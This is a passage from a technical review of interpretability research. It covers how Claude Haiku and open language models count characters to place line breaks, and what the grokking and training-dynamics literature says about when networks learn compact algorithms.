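As two character counts get further apart, the similarity between Haiku's vectors for them falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues show that such ripples are optimal in a simplified model. They start with the ideal case, in which each point on a circle resembles only its neighbours, and write the similarities as a sum of waves. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the strongest waves, which produces the ripples. The ripples also appeared in a simulation where 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their nearest neighbours and repelled all others.

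This could explain why waves appear in so many networks that work with numbers. Waves efficiently fit an ordered quantity into a few dimensions, whatever the network does with it afterwards. That is another reason not to infer the clock algorithm from a helix alone.

### Rotating one curve onto another

Haiku stores the length of each earlier line at the line break that ends it, on a second curve. Certain attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare this length with the current count. On a simple circle, where the count i sits at the angle wi, the attention score for a line of width k would be

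cos(w(i + ε − k)).

The score is highest when the width k equals the count i plus the offset ε. A head with an offset of 8 would therefore respond most strongly when the count is 42 and the width is 50. The score has the same expression as the last step of the clock algorithm, with a fixed offset in place of the second number. Because a rotation shifts every point by the same angle, one matrix works for all counts and widths.

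Gurnee and colleagues checked this in the weights by passing the probe directions for counts and widths through the query and key matrices of a boundary head. In the residual stream, the maximum cosine similarity between the two sets of directions was only about 0.25. After the head's matrices, it was close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

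One head cannot measure the remaining space by itself, because its output can be similar at different distances. One boundary head, for instance, produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model combines about three heads with different offsets. The first head's output varies most when 0–10 or 15–20 characters remain, the second's from 10 to 20, and the third's from 5 to 15. Their outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve, and two directions capture 92% of its variance. Here too, removing the two directions had a large effect only on the prediction of line breaks. By moving the activations along this curve in the aluminum example, the researchers could control whether the model ended the line.

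This comparison is the part of the mechanism most like a compact algorithm. The same rotation works for every width in the range the researchers studied, and for other separators, such as double line breaks or vertical bars.

### Whether the next word fits

The model must then compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations about 90% of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token. The two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions. If we plot the remaining space on one axis and the word's length on the other, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't. "Tin", at (8, 4), fits, but "aluminum", at (8, 9), doesn't.

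In the model's activations, the boundary is a plane in three dimensions. The researchers fitted it to the averages and tested it on real text, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. This means the plane correctly ranks 91% of randomly chosen pairs of one place where the line should end and one where it shouldn't. Some errors arise because the model predicts the wrong next word.

A fully general procedure would transfer probability from every word that is too long for the line to the line break. Haiku doesn't seem to do this. When the researchers removed the line breaks from a prompt, the model's next-word predictions differed a lot from those at the end of a line, and such a transfer would not produce the differences they saw. The model may predict line breaks using only the most likely next word.

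### A count based on average token length

Haiku obtains the count in a less tidy way. An attention head averages its inputs, so it can't directly add up token lengths. It can get around this by putting its leftover attention on the last line break. For example, a head could give 5% of its attention to each token since the line break and the rest to the line break itself. If each token contributes its length and the line break contributes zero, the output is 5% of the character count. This would work for lines of up to 20 tokens.

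The real heads are rougher. One head in the first layer attends only to the line break for about four tokens and promotes counts of 5–20. After about eight tokens, it no longer attends to the line break and defaults to a count of 40, or five characters per token. It then lowers the estimate if the tokens are short and raises it if they are long. If each word, the number and the comma in the example line are single tokens, the line has eight tokens, so the default is already close to the true count of 42.

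Other heads do the same with different offsets. The five most important heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues report that they left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention affects the count four times as much.

Each head makes a coarse guess that is useful for only part of a line, so this stage is much like a patchwork. But the heads follow one scheme with different settings, similar to how the circles in a pizza network repeat one procedure at different frequencies. The result is an estimate, and after layer 1, probes for the 150 separate counts still have a typical error of five characters, whereas a single character decides the aluminum example. Later layers make the estimate more precise.

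### Symbols that disrupt the count

In git diffs, which list changes to a program's code, the symbols @@ mark a place where it can make sense to restart the count. Some counting heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to @@ instead. Gurnee and colleagues predicted that inserting @@ into ordinary prose would disrupt the count, and it did. With @@ in the aluminum example, the model no longer predicted the line break reliably, even though the line was just as long as before.

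They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most reduced the probability of a line break somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few, such as >>, }} and ||, disrupted it much more, and most of these are used in code or as separators. Pairs that drew more of the counting heads' attention tended to affect the prediction more. The insertion also changed the model's answers when the researchers asked it directly to compare the lengths of two texts.

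This result supports the proposed mechanism, because the prediction came from the behaviour of specific heads. It also shows that the mechanism depends on learned cues, which the heads use to find the start of the line. A cue that is reliable in code gives the wrong answer in prose. A general comparison can therefore fail when the narrow rule that supplies its inputs fails.

### Parts without an explanation

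Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width. It might use the longest line, or an average that favours recent ones. They also did not study words made of several tokens, documents whose width changes, or cases where several next words of different lengths are plausible. Some features respond to the same range of counts but prefer different line widths, so the count is not completely separate from the width.

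Another limitation is that the interventions test one stage at a time. The researchers did not replace the whole mechanism with the proposed formulas and measure how well the model still placed its line breaks. A test of the whole mechanism separated the rival explanations of the permutation networks. The geometric account of Haiku has no rival yet, but we don't know how much of the model's accuracy it would preserve.

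### The same curve in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's weights, so their replications have to use models with public weights. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and tested several model families. For each model, they found the layer where a linear probe best predicts the character count, then measured the share of variance among the average activations that the three strongest directions capture.

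| Model | Correct line breaks | Probe R² | Variance in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (all Gemma-3 models) | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all GPT-2 models) | 0.36 | 79% |

Most of the models have a smooth curve that differs from Haiku's. Three directions capture about the same share of the variance as six do in Haiku, and the count is easiest to read in layers 3–18 rather than at the very start. The largest GPT-2 model does much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training data matter more.

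The T-Tech researchers' test is difficult to compare with the one on Haiku because every line had the same maximum width. The characters used and the characters left always added up to about 150, so a probe could not distinguish the two counts. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by mixing widths. The T-Tech researchers also report that in the stronger models the curve makes a full turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. But their method for finding the main directions tends to produce waves about as long as the range of the data, so this period may reflect the test more than the models.

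All of this evidence is correlational. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama-3.1-8B, which also has a helix-like curve for the count. Removing the curve's three main directions at layer 5 sharply increased the errors at every width tested, while removing three random directions had little effect. Llama is less precise than Haiku appears to be. It missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average across widths up to 300, and did worst on long lines with few earlier lines to learn from.

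Todd and colleagues also trained a small set of additional weights to move the count closer to an ideal helix, without any feedback on the model's predictions. This reduced the average error to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. When they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from other changes that the training caused. Llama needs the curve to break lines well, but the curve's imperfect shape doesn't explain most of the model's errors.

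### One mechanism for several tasks

A compact algorithm should be reusable, and there is some evidence of this in a larger model. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes a sentence of a fixed length that must end in a given word. They found a circuit that compares the current position with the target length and estimates how much remains, using the same geometric arrangement as the line-breaking mechanism. The model also uses this circuit for other tasks, including some where it must infer the target length from context. This makes the mechanism look less like a special rule for line breaks. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

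*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) reports more mixed results for two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. The paper looked for similar curves for the depth of nested brackets, code indentation, table position and number size. For bracket depth and table columns, one direction captured more than 90% of the variance among the averages. Indentation needed two or three directions. Number size needed four or five, and its averages followed no clear order.

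Even the clean cases are weaker than they look. In one Gemma model, the averages for bracket depths from 2 to 10 were almost identical, so the single direction may mainly separate depth zero from everything else. The models also differed in how they used the curves, with attention heads in Qwen rearranging the geometry for indentation much more than heads in the Gemma models did. Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves appear when the model can read a value directly from the current token. Haiku's character count doesn't fit this explanation, because it depends on every token since the last line break. Bassi and Tomar also tested only whether probes could still read the values after an intervention, not whether the models' predictions changed.

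### Natural tasks and clean mechanisms

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is so clear because line breaking is a natural task for a language model. It is common in the training text, and even very small models can do it given enough context. They expect models to have cleaner mechanisms for tasks they consistently do well, and recommend studying those tasks rather than ones chosen for their theoretical interest. If they are right, some of the messiness found in earlier studies may come from the choice of task.

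Results from the open models only partly support this hypothesis. As expected, GPT-2 places few line breaks correctly and has the least orderly curve. But the count is slightly easier to read from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, which gets far more line breaks right. It is also hard to read from Gemma-3-4B, even though the Gemma-3 models do well. Accuracy doesn't guarantee a clean mechanism either, since Llama3-8B adds accurately with neurons that researchers can describe only roughly. A proper test would compare many tasks, measuring separately how common each one is in training and how much of the behaviour a short explanation covers.

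The Haiku study shows that a commercial model can contain a compact comparison procedure, but it provides little evidence about how much of the model's behaviour works this way. If researchers choose tasks because they expect clean mechanisms, the mechanisms they publish will be cleaner than average.

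## Training conditions that produce compact algorithms

If researchers knew which training conditions produce compact algorithms, they could estimate how common these algorithms are in large models without reverse-engineering each model. Most of the evidence comes from modular addition, where researchers can train hundreds of small networks and change one condition at a time. This evidence explains fairly well why those networks learn algorithms that use waves, but it is less informative about tasks with no known short solution.

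### Weight decay and the cost of memorizing

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an explanation of why weight decay favours general circuits. A network that already answers every training example correctly can still reduce its loss by raising the logits of the right answers. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. The researchers call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, training should strengthen the more efficient one and weaken the other.

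Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data, much as Nanda and colleagues had speculated, because memorizing needs more weight for each new example, while a general circuit does not. Suppose that memorizing needs 1 unit of weight per example and the general circuit needs a fixed 400 units (both numbers are invented). Memorizing then needs less weight at 100 examples, but more at 1,000. The two need the same weight at 400 examples, which is the critical dataset size. Making weight decay ten times as strong multiplies the penalty on both circuits by ten, so the critical size stays the same.

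Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two ready-made look-up tables, one general and one memorized, whose influence on the answer could grow during training. When the general table was more efficient but gained influence more slowly, the test loss fell late. When it was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables gained influence equally fast, the test loss fell immediately, so a network can learn a general circuit without grokking.

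The researchers then tested four predictions on one-layer transformers that added modulo 113:

1. Memorizing should become more expensive with more data, while the general circuit's cost should stay the same. They trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize. These needed larger weights to reach a given logit as the number of examples grew. Networks that relied almost entirely on waves did not.
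2. A network that has generalized should go back to memorizing if it continues training on too few examples. Below a certain number, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The researchers call this ungrokking.
3. The size at which this happens should not depend on the strength of weight decay, and it did not.
4. Near the critical size, a network might keep a mixture of both circuits. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least 6 clearly ended with intermediate accuracy.

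Ungrokking is the most convincing result. When the networks were trained on only a subset of their original examples, they lost a rule that still fitted all of that data, which would be hard to explain without competition between circuits. The fourth result is weaker evidence, because the theory was also compatible with one circuit fully displacing the other.

Weight decay does not seem to be necessary. Nanda and colleagues' networks kept memorizing when trained without regularization, but other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, though it takes longer. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* notes that Andrey Gromov found periodic weights in 2023 after plain gradient descent with no regularization. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent, like weight decay, favors efficient circuits.

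A bigger gap is that the theory compares a general circuit with memorization and leaves out patchworks. Varma and colleagues say their explanation relies on there being no circuits between the two. Suppose that 60 narrow rules cover every possible input, and each adds 5 units to the weight-decay penalty. The patchwork's penalty is 300 however many examples there are, so weight decay would favour it over the 400-unit general circuit even with unlimited data. More data would help the general circuit only if the new examples required new rules, as longer numbers did in the earlier example of two ways to add. The variety of the data may therefore matter more than the amount.

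### Why wide margins favour waves

Circuit efficiency doesn't explain why the general circuit should consist of waves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derive the waves from the margin, the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong answer's logit. A dataset's margin is the smallest margin of any example in it. Since larger weights would increase every margin, they compare networks with the same total weight. They rely on an earlier theorem that, as the penalty on weights becomes very weak, the network with the lowest penalized loss approaches the largest possible margin.

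Their network has one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. A neuron adds a weight u(a) for the first number to a weight v(b) for the second, squares the result and multiplies it by an output weight w(c) for each candidate c. If the three lists of weights are written as sums of waves with aligned phases, a neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to

u₁v₁w₁ + u₂v₂w₂ + u₃v₃w₃ + …,

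where u₁, v₁ and w₁ are the strengths of the first frequency in the three lists. The penalty limits the sum of the squares of all these strengths.

A neuron therefore contributes most when it concentrates on one frequency. If it has a strength of 1 in each list at a single frequency, it contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Splitting the same sum of squared strengths evenly between two frequencies reduces each strength to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, for a total of 0.71. Splitting it among ten frequencies reduces the total to 0.32.

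Morwani and colleagues prove that every neuron in a maximum-margin network uses a single frequency, and that its output phase is the sum of its two input phases. Other solutions also classify every input pair correctly, but with smaller margins. Gromov had already constructed such periodic networks by hand, and the new result gives a reason why training would produce them rather than other solutions.

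The proof relies on an unusual penalty, the sum of the cubes of the neurons' total weights. With ordinary weight decay and ReLU, the strongest frequency accounted for only about 90% of a typical neuron's input wave power. The theorem also describes the best possible network, which gradient descent might not find, although the trained networks' margins approached the predicted maximum.

A maximum-margin network also uses every frequency. This matches the earlier networks without a trainable embedding table, but not Nanda and colleagues' transformers, which used only a few frequencies. A similar theorem for permutations predicts that every representation except the trivial one will appear. The theorem requires at least 1,190 neurons for permutations of five objects. The networks in the earlier dispute over permutations had only 128, which may be why they used so few representations.

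These networks trained on every possible pair, so they never had to predict an unseen one. They still learned regular waves. The network that learned to draw a skull also saw every input but developed a fragmented mechanism. Complete data therefore doesn't prevent a compact solution, at least when training penalizes fragmented ones more heavily.

### Competition between frequencies

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains how each neuron arrives at its single frequency. A neuron starts with random weights, which contain a little of every frequency. In this network both numbers share the same input weights, so the output phase has to be twice the input phase. At each frequency, the mismatch between the two is

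D = 2 × input phase − output phase.

A frequency grows at a rate proportional to cos D, where D is its phase mismatch, while its phases rotate towards alignment at a speed proportional to sin D. A well-aligned frequency starts growing immediately, but one with a mismatch of 90° has to rotate first. Growth also accelerates as a frequency gets stronger, so the frequency that comes to dominate is usually the one that started out strong and well aligned. The proof assumes very small starting weights and neurons that square their inputs.

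A single neuron's output is noisy, and the network becomes accurate by adding up many neurons. If all frequencies appear equally often and their phases are evenly spread, most of the noise cancels, and the logits have a peak at x + y and two half-height peaks at 2x and 2y. For 5 + 4 modulo 23, the main peak is at 9 and the smaller ones are at 10 and 8. The network still gets the right answer despite the smaller peaks, but it needs enough neurons for the noise to cancel.

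The researchers also trained a network on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay, and divided grokking into three stages:

- **Memorization.** The network first learns pairs whose mirror image, such as 4 + 5 for 5 + 4, is also in the training data. It learns the remaining training pairs later. All frequencies grow, but at different rates.
- **First generalization stage.** The leading frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay shrinks the others. The test loss drops sharply.
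- **Second generalization stage.** From about step 10,000, weight decay becomes the dominant force, and accuracy slowly approaches 100%.

This resembles the memorization, circuit formation and cleanup that Nanda and colleagues described. In their transformer, however, the total size of the weights fell while the circuit formed. Here it kept growing during the first generalization stage, so a declining weight size is not a reliable sign that a circuit is forming.

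### Discovering or sharpening an algorithm

If the waves develop during memorization, the later jump in accuracy might only reflect the sharpening of an algorithm the network already contains. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* supports this view with the idealized networks described earlier. They added accurately, even though their phases came from networks that had trained with 30% wrong labels and did not add accurately.

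Networks trained on correct labels are more relevant to ordinary grokking. When they first reached 99% accuracy on the training pairs, they got no unseen pairs right. Idealized networks built from their weights at that moment reached 85%. The same procedure applied to random weights gave chance accuracy, so training must have supplied the useful information.

However, the idealized networks gave every neuron the same strength and removed all biases, the constants that a network adds to its neurons' inputs. Versions that kept the strengths and biases learned by that early point had an accuracy of 37–63% instead of 68–85%, depending on the share of wrong labels. The method also needs little information, since networks of the same size built from random input phases, with each output phase set to the sum of the two input phases, reached 98.5%. The extraction therefore mainly shows that many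 neurons already followed this phase rule. The method can also miss an algorithm. It recovered almost nothing from networks that used a different activation function, tanh, and had generalized almost perfectly.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested the learned features without idealizing them. They trained 20 networks to add modulo 31, using an optimizer whose steps have a fixed length even when the gradient is small. Over a window of 7,500 updates, every network answered all its training pairs correctly, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to more than 90%.

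At various points during training, the researchers also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs. The fitted layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. The hidden activations were also still changing. The share of their variation that depends only on the sum rose from about 2% to 12%, compared with 40% in a maximum-margin network.

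The jump in accuracy therefore seems to come more from refining a partly learned algorithm than from finding a new one. The algorithm is still unfinished at the end of memorization, because both the network's hidden features and the way it uses them to produce outputs have yet to improve. These results also show that poor test accuracy is only weak evidence that a network lacks compact structure, and that a network can keep learning after its training loss flattens.

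### Data coverage and small numerical differences

Even with a suitable task and weight decay, a training run may fail to generalize. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, from July 2026, measured how often this happens in a transformer with 11,856 weights. Its tasks used digits from 0 to 9, and a run counted as successful if it reached 70% accuracy on unseen inputs.

The share of possible inputs in the training data had the clearest effect. For the task a × b + c × d modulo 10, no run succeeded with 8% or 10% of the inputs, three of five succeeded with 20%, and all five succeeded with 40%. Someone who tried only 8% might have concluded that the network was too small. The required share also depended on the number of possible answers. With 2,000 training examples, all ten runs succeeded for modulus 8, but only four of ten did for modulus 10.

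As weight decay increased, the success rate rose from 20% to 90%, then fell to zero. This may be consistent with Varma and colleagues' finding that the critical dataset size is independent of weight decay. They trained their networks until accuracy settled, while these runs had a limited number of passes through the data, so the runs with weak weight decay may have needed more time.

The outcome of some runs also depended on rounding errors. Changing the number of processor threads changes the order in which a computer adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the results. This alone reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 comparisons between runs with the same seed. Switching from a CPU to a GPU reversed it in 19 of 100. Neither change had a detectable effect on the overall success rate, but a researcher who compared single runs could easily have reported an effect.

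The study measured generalization, which doesn't establish that the network learned a compact algorithm. The network didn't arrange its digits on the circle found in larger models. In another experiment, two specialist networks that each learned part of a task succeeded together in all ten runs, while a single network with the same amount of data failed in all ten. The specialists had so few possible inputs that they could memorize most of them. A system made of memorized parts can therefore handle new combinations.

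### Features supplied in advance

One might expect a network to find a compact solution more easily if it started with the right waves. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, gave a model a fixed set of waves and trained only a linear output layer to compute a − b modulo 97. The correct solution needs just one of the waves. There were 3,763 training pairs, and the number of waves made a large difference:

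| Waves available | Best accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| 1,089 | 100% |
| 2,401 | 91% |
| 3,249 | 51% |
| 4,225 | 18.5% |

In an even larger set, accuracy fell to 7%. The model never grokked, meaning it never went through a long period of memorization followed by generalization. Earlier in 2026, Xu, Vardi and Safran had proved that a similar model with random features does grok.

On a limited sample, the irrelevant waves partly resemble the correct one, and weight decay can suppress the differences that would separate them. Let λ be the strength of weight decay and μ a measure of how strongly the training data constrain some direction in the weights. The fraction of squared error that remains in that direction after training is

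(λ / (μ + λ))².

With weight decay λ = 0.01, a well-constrained direction (μ = 1) keeps 0.01% of its error, but a poorly constrained one (μ = 0.001) keeps 83%. More training cannot remove this error, because the penalized loss is already at its minimum. In Varma and colleagues' account, weight decay favours the general circuit, but here it prevents generalization.

The result applies to fixed features with a linear output layer and one strength of weight decay. Kam and colleagues expect delayed generalization to return as weight decay approaches zero. The contrast with Morwani and colleagues' networks suggests that being able to change features matters. Neurons in those networks multiply learned weights, so concentrating on one frequency increases the margin. This concentration has no such benefit in a linear layer with a squared penalty, which tends to spread weight over features that look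 alike on the training data.

### Constraints imposed by design

Designers can also build a preference for certain solutions into the network. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, replaced ReLU with the sine function in networks that add a list of numbers modulo p. Two neurons are then enough. If s is the ordinary sum, they can compute sin(2πs/p) and cos(2πs/p), and the output weights can combine these into

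cos(2π(s − c)/p)

for each candidate c. This is the last step of the clock algorithm at a single frequency. If the neurons have biases, the same two can handle lists of any length.

A ReLU network without biases needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons to add m numbers modulo p exactly, which comes to ten neurons for a thousand numbers modulo 97. The same network also cannot be exact for both of two list lengths that leave different remainders when divided by p. In experiments, sine networks stayed almost perfectly accurate on lists far longer than those in training, while the accuracy of ReLU networks fell to chance.

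This is good evidence that the right constraint can produce a general solution. But Huang and Li could choose a periodic function because they knew the task was periodic, and designers of language models rarely know that much about what a model should learn.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from November 2025, are trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each component can connect to only a few others. This constraint doesn't assume a particular solution. Barez and colleagues class weight-sparse training among methods that make a network easier to interpret by design, since a researcher has fewer connections to trace.

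A sparse circuit is not necessarily a compact algorithm. Each narrow rule in a patchwork may need only a few connections, whereas the clock algorithm uses few waves but many connections, because it gives every number a non-zero position on every circle. A limit on connections could therefore favour a look-up table over a wave-based algorithm. If researchers find a compact algorithm in a sparse model, the constraint may have produced it, so it would be weak evidence about ordinary dense models trained on the same data.

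### Necessary, sufficient and helpful conditions

In the table, a condition is sufficient if it reliably produces a compact algorithm by itself. The ratings apply to the small networks in these studies. They are also based on the earlier results about sorting and number representations.

| Condition | Strength of evidence | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The task has a short solution that the network can represent | Certain, because it follows from the definition | Necessary but not sufficient, since models with the right waves available can still fail |
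| Training data cover enough of the possible inputs | Strong, from ungrokking and repeated runs | Necessary for generalization in these tasks but not sufficient |
| Weight decay | Strong for modular addition, weak for choosing between a patchwork and a compact algorithm | Helpful within a certain range, harmful when too strong |
| Pressure towards wide margins | Strong in theory, but for simplified networks and an unusual penalty | Sufficient for single-frequency neurons in the proven case, if training finds the optimum |
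| Training continues after the network fits its data | Strong where grokking occurs | Helpful, but unnecessary if the general circuit develops quickly |
| Features can change during training | Moderate, from comparing different kinds of model | Helpful |
| Favourable starting weights | Strong for modular addition and sorting | Helpful, and can decide which solution a network learns |
| Suitable tokens and context | Moderate, since most tests used probes | Helpful |
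| An activation function that matches the task | Strong for modular addition | Helpful when designers know the structure of the solution |
| Sparse weights | Weak as evidence about dense models | Neither necessary nor sufficient |

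## How frontier training compares with those conditions

The evidence about training conditions comes mostly from small networks that each learn one task. A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of mixed text, and then usually goes through reinforcement learning. Outsiders can only partly check how far this process meets the same conditions. The leading closed laboratories publish evaluations of their models, but generally not the size and mix of the training data, how often documents repeat, or the optimizer settings. Figures for these have to come from open models and research models, which may differ from the most capable ones.

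### Six conditions side by side

**Coverage.** The modular addition networks trained on 30% of all possible pairs. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes a corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens. Many input domains are much larger than that. For example, there are 81 trillion pairs of seven-digit numbers. But a network may not need to train on a large share of the domain. The sorting networks trained on a minute fraction of all possible lists, and some still learned to sort lists much longer than those in training.

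Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on each of its 3,830 pairs about 10,000 times before it generalized. Pretraining often takes only one pass through the data, as Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) note in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* However, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 deliberately repeated better documents more often, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this worked better than simply filtering out poor ones.

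**Weight decay.** *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), a study of research models, uses a default weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0004. In the common form of weight decay, these settings shrink each weight by 0.004% per step. Nanda and colleagues used a weight decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, which shrinks weights 25 times as fast. Even at the slower rate, a weight that no longer reduces errors would lose 63% of its size in 25,000 steps. At the 2026 study's batch size, that is about 26 billion tokens, a small part of a modern training run.

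In modular addition, errors on the training pairs almost vanish, so weight decay can become the main influence on the weights. A language model's average loss never gets close to zero, but the loss varies widely between tokens. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured the losses of several language models on about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but a minority of tokens with losses of 5–10 bits dominated the average.

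The remaining two conditions, the number of tasks and the demand for exact answers, differ most clearly:

| Condition | Modular addition networks | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the input domain | 30% of all pairs | Nearly complete for one-digit sums, minute for long numbers |
| Repetition of data | About 10,000 passes before generalization | About one pass for most documents |
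| Weight decay | Shrinks weights by 0.1% per step | About 0.004% per step in one research recipe |
| Training after the loss is low | Thousands of passes | Only on the parts of the data the model already predicts well |
| Tasks sharing the weights | One | An unknown but very large number |
| Demand for exact answers | One right answer per input | Weak in much of pretraining, strong when a checker rewards only right answers |

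### Why the conditions may not carry over

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) suggests that trying to produce general circuits by training for longer on less text would usually make a model worse. The researchers trained small language models on 3.2 billion tokens in total, either all different or 100 million tokens repeated 32 times. Repetition raised the loss on unseen text from 1.113 to 1.868 bits per byte with the Muon optimizer, and from 1.153 to 1.761 with AdamW.

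Ordinary text contains many details that follow no short rule, so a model that sees it repeatedly can reduce its training loss by memorizing them. The experiment doesn't rule out grokking on particular subtasks, because an average over all text could hide it. Thirty-two passes are also few compared with the number used in modular addition experiments. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that the damage depends on both how much text repeats and how often, so the number of passes alone is a poor predictor of it.

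A language model also has many other ways to reduce its loss. Two-digit addition has 179 possible sums, so a model that guesses uniformly among them has a loss of ln 179 = 5.19. If the rules about rough size in the patchwork described earlier narrow the answer to nine candidates, the loss falls to ln 9 = 2.20, a 58% reduction. A network trained only on addition can then improve only by fixing the remaining errors, but a language model might reduce its total loss more by using the same weights to learn something about spelling or geography.

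### Why they may hold for particular subtasks

Even a rare subtask can come up often in a large corpus. One that appears once per billion tokens would appear 12,500 times in 12.5 trillion tokens. To match the 38 million presentations that Nanda and colleagues' network needed, a subtask would have to appear about once every 330,000 tokens, which is plausible for small sums, dates or line breaks.

Most of these examples would also be new to the model. Varma and colleagues argue that memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows, so training on each document once may favour general circuits more than training on a small set thousands of times does. But it would not necessarily favour general circuits over a patchwork of heuristics.

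Competition for capacity could have a similar effect. If several tasks need the same intermediate result, one shared circuit takes up less of the network than a separate circuit for each task, and every task helps train the shared circuit. A separate line of research studies whether networks actually learn in such reusable units.

### Skills as discrete units

Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network's knowledge consists of discrete units, which they call quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, and a network has either learned it or not. Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first. If the k-th quantum is useful on a share of examples

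p_k ∝ k^−(α+1),

then a network that has learned the first n quanta has a loss above the minimum that is proportional to n^−α. This would explain why the average loss falls smoothly with model size even if each skill appears suddenly.

One experiment tested this idea with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contain an odd number of ones. The network learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

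The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, the exponent α for model size was about 0.083, which implies that halving the reducible loss would take more than 4,000 times as many quanta. But on most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several quanta contribute to such tokens, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

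They also tried to find quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how the model's weights would have to change to predict each one better. Many of the 400 groups made sense, including one for continuing number sequences. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, and the predicted exponent was −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this is only a weak test of the prediction.

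Later research has found other gaps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that the groups often don't match any interpretable skill, and that the theory doesn't account for how skills build on one another.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) addresses the second objection. In its version, the time to learn a quantum is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that need the quantum and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. A network that has learned a useful building block can therefore learn a later skill much faster.

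They trained networks on pairs of logical tasks in which the "child" task could build on the result of the "parent". When child tasks were only 1.1 times as common as parent tasks, the networks learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, the networks learned most of the children first, apparently through direct shortcuts. This suggests that networks could learn the same functions through a shared procedure or separate ones, depending on the data. The experiment used only three random seeds and artificial tasks, but it is a reason to doubt that limited capacity always favours reuse.

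The hypothesis of discrete units, or quanta, is neutral between compact algorithms and a patchwork of heuristics. A model could contain millions of quanta, including a general procedure for addition and a separate rule for each of many other cases.

### Grokking during pretraining

Li and colleagues looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Each layer of such a model sends a token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. The researchers compared ten checkpoints on mathematics, code, commonsense questions and chemistry, using 10,000 training texts and 10,000 test questions for each. They counted a text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. Before testing a checkpoint, they briefly trained it to follow instructions.

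They then matched groups of training texts with groups of similar test questions. In the four mathematics pairs they show, accuracy rose only after the loss on the training texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later. They call this local grokking because different groups went through it at different times.

During the delay, after the loss had levelled off, different texts began to take more similar routes through the model's experts, especially in the early layers. In the last layer, the routes became more varied. Test accuracy was higher when routes were more similar, with correlations of −0.93 to −0.98 between accuracy and the average difference between routes.

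This is evidence that a language model keeps reorganizing after its training loss flattens, but there are several reasons to doubt that it is the same process as in modular addition:

- With about one pass through the data, the model can reach a low loss on a text before it has seen it. What the researchers call memorization may already be generalization.
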